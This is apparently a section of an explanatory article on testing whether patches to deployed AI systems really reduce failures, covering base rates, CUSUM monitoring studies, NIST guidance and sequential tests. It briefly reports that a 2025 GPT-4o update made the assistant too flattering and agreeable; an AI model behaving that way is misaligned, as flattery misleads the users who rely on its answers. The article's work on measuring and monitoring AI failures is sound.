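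A single signal that a patch worked is less trustworthy when few patches work. Only about 12% of Spotify's randomised product experiments end in a shipped improvement. If an operator's patches succeeded at the same rate, a test with a 5% false-signal rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real drop would confirm 108 good patches and 44 useless ones out of 1,000, so 29% of its confirmations would be false. Patches for a fault with a known cause should succeed much more often than new product ideas, but the calculation is a reason to set a stricter threshold for speculative prompt changes.

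Teams at Spotify also roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as crash rate or listening session length, got worse in a way no offline evaluation had flagged. A falling count of bad recommendations would confirm only that the judge now flags fewer of them.

Some failures are harder to define than a bad recommendation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the assistant too flattering and agreeable. Flattery is a matter of degree, so confirming that the rollback reduced it requires a written rule for when an answer counts as a failure. With a rollback, the earlier version already exists, so the operator can run both versions on the same prompts and score the answers blind.

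### CUSUM charts on AI systems

Researchers have tried Page's CUSUM on AI systems, but mainly to detect deterioration. In 2024, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, from the US Food and Drug Administration and several universities, tested it on simulated changes to medical models and reported the results in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*. They first simulated a daily performance score that fell from 0.86 to 0.83. They then monitored the specificity of a real model that looks for cancer in mammograms. Specificity is the share of cancer-free examinations that the model correctly clears. After 60 simulated days with 100 examinations each, they applied a noise-removing filter to the images.

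Each day, their CUSUM adds the score's departure from the old average, minus a fixed allowance. The table gives the allowance and threshold in standard deviations of the daily score.

| Simulated change | Allowance | Threshold | Average days to detect | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls from 0.86 to 0.83 | 0.6 | 4 | 26.5 | 404 |
| Score falls from 0.86 to 0.83 | 0.6 | 5 | 37 | 1,251 |
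| Score falls from 0.86 to 0.83 | 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 |
| Specificity rises from 0.837 to 0.876 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| Specificity rises from 0.837 to 0.876 | 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |

The score fell by 0.6 standard deviations. An allowance of 0.6 cancels that fall exactly, so the total did not drift upward even after the change. With an allowance of 1, the total drifted downward and could signal only through a run of chance variation. The usual allowance is half the change, or 0.3 here. By a standard approximation, it would have shortened the 26.5 days to about 21 with equally rare false alarms.

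The filter was meant to represent harmful drift, but it raised the model's specificity, lowering the false-positive rate from 16.3% to 12.4%. This part of the study therefore tested, in effect, whether a CUSUM can detect an improvement, and the CUSUM detected this one after about 410 examinations on average. False positives were much more common than the assistant's failures, and the monitored images contained no cancers. A model that cleared every image would have had perfect specificity while missing every cancer, so the chart alone couldn't show that the filter had made the model better.

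*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) had less success with single conversations. Models tracked budgets, stock and similar information over 100 turns, with a known correct answer at every turn. In some dialogues, the questions became harder at a scheduled point, and a CUSUM had 33 turns to detect the resulting drop in accuracy. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini. Without changes, they caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B.

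The monitor's design was part of the problem. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and discarded the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the individual answers, using the first 30 turns as the baseline. On Llama, it detected 14 of 18 drifting dialogues but gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 dialogues without a scheduled change.

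A single conversation also contains too little data. In simulations that started at 80% accuracy, the original kind of monitor had an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. The drops in the real dialogues were 10 to 30 points. Combining six dialogues at each turn made a 20-point drop detectable, and combining 18 made a 10-point drop detectable. For the assistant, a 100-turn conversation would average one failure before the patch and half a failure after it, so only a test across many conversations could confirm the repair.

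Checking the monitor also takes data. Şenol calculates that if 12 streams without a change produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

The same experiments show why a repair shouldn't be confirmed with measures that don't require correct answers. When GPT-4o-mini kept its full conversation history, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. But the text similarity of its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an operator who tracked only that score would have seen an apparent improvement. Agreement between the final answers in those replies did fall, but only from 0.79 to 0.64, and long after most of the accuracy had gone. A model that has settled on a wrong version of the facts can keep reasoning from it in much the same way.

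Şenol found an effective remedy in replacing the conversation history with a short, verified summary of the current facts. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy, this raised accuracy over turns 21 to 100 from 10–14% to 82–86%. But Şenol confirmed the benefit by comparing a fixed sample of 30 complete dialogues per model, and used the CUSUM only to look for deterioration.

### What the guidance leaves open

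Operators have little official guidance on how to run such tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI and reviewed 87 papers. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), found no trusted, shared standards for monitoring methods or tools. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, and different uses of AI required different measures.

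One workshop participant called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another said it was unclear what operators planned to do after detecting an anomaly. These are opinions rather than measurements of how often companies neglect uncertainty, but they fit the Anthropic incidents, for which the company published dates and causes without margins of error.

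Rao and colleagues also describe a conflict between monitoring and privacy. Anthropic faced it in 2025, when privacy controls on users' conversations slowed the search for the bugs.

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for medical AI. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Clinicians often check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices it. Dolin and colleagues propose formal tests with stated error rates, first for a change in the data and then for a loss of performance larger than a chosen tolerance. If performance has fallen, the hospital should look for the groups of patients most affected.

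Their tests would need to be reversed to confirm a repair, because the null hypothesis is that the model still performs acceptably. Suppose an operator can tolerate a failure rate of 0.5% and checks 100 requests from the assistant after a useless patch that leaves the rate at 1%. With a 5% error limit, such a test would need at least three failures to reject the claim that the rate is acceptable, so the assistant would pass 92% of the time. Fewer data would make it even more likely to pass. A test meant to confirm a repair therefore has to assume that the patch failed until the data show otherwise.

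Another objection to relying on formal tests is that a model that keeps learning from new data can adapt without waiting for a test. Dolin and colleagues reply that such models need a steady supply of correct labels, can deteriorate unnoticed and are hard to audit because they keep changing. Bayesian methods can give the probability that a change has occurred, but they depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Conformal methods, which measure how unusual new cases are, need fewer assumptions about the data but tend to react late.

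Formal tests have some of the same weaknesses. They also need correct labels to measure performance, and the proposed tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which bursts of failures would violate. The proposal covers models that predict outcomes and excludes language models, whose varying answers and invented facts raise further problems. A test's stated error rate also covers only the sources of error that the test includes. Saberidokht's objection from practice is that a statistically significant difference can reverse when a different judge scores the answers.

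### Sequential tests of AI repairs

It is hard to find a published case in which a sequential test confirmed that a patch lowered a deployed AI system's failure rate. The accounts from Anthropic, Airbnb and Spotify don't describe one. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, since they write incident reports mainly to explain what went wrong.

The closest example is the betting test on doctors' edits at the University of California, San Francisco, which detected a known model update. But it was a test for any change, so it didn't confirm that a particular failure had become rarer.

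Research on automatic repair sets standards for evidence, though for different problems. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tries several repairs from the same earlier point in each flagged agent run. Rerunning the agent without a repair rescued 16% of the runs, so the study counts only a repair's improvement over that rate. One repair sent arithmetic to a calculator that the agent already had. It should have fixed the most common kind of failure, but it showed no clear advantage over a rerun (p = 0.17). These experiments test whether a repair rescues a run that is already failing, not whether it makes failures rarer in later traffic.

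*EvalRx* (2026) comes closer to testing a patch before release. Its agents look for patterns in a model's failures, set the test for each suspected cause before seeing the result, and then propose a repair. The repaired model replaces the current one only if the improvement is confirmed on data the agents did not use to develop the repair. Otherwise, they keep the current model and try again.

Automation makes it easy to try many repairs, so the operator has to divide the error limit among more attempts. With 20 attempts, a total limit of 5% leaves 0.25% for each. Wald's test for the assistant would then require evidence of 400 to 1 for a repair instead of 20 to 1, which takes about 3,900 requests on average if the repair meets its target.
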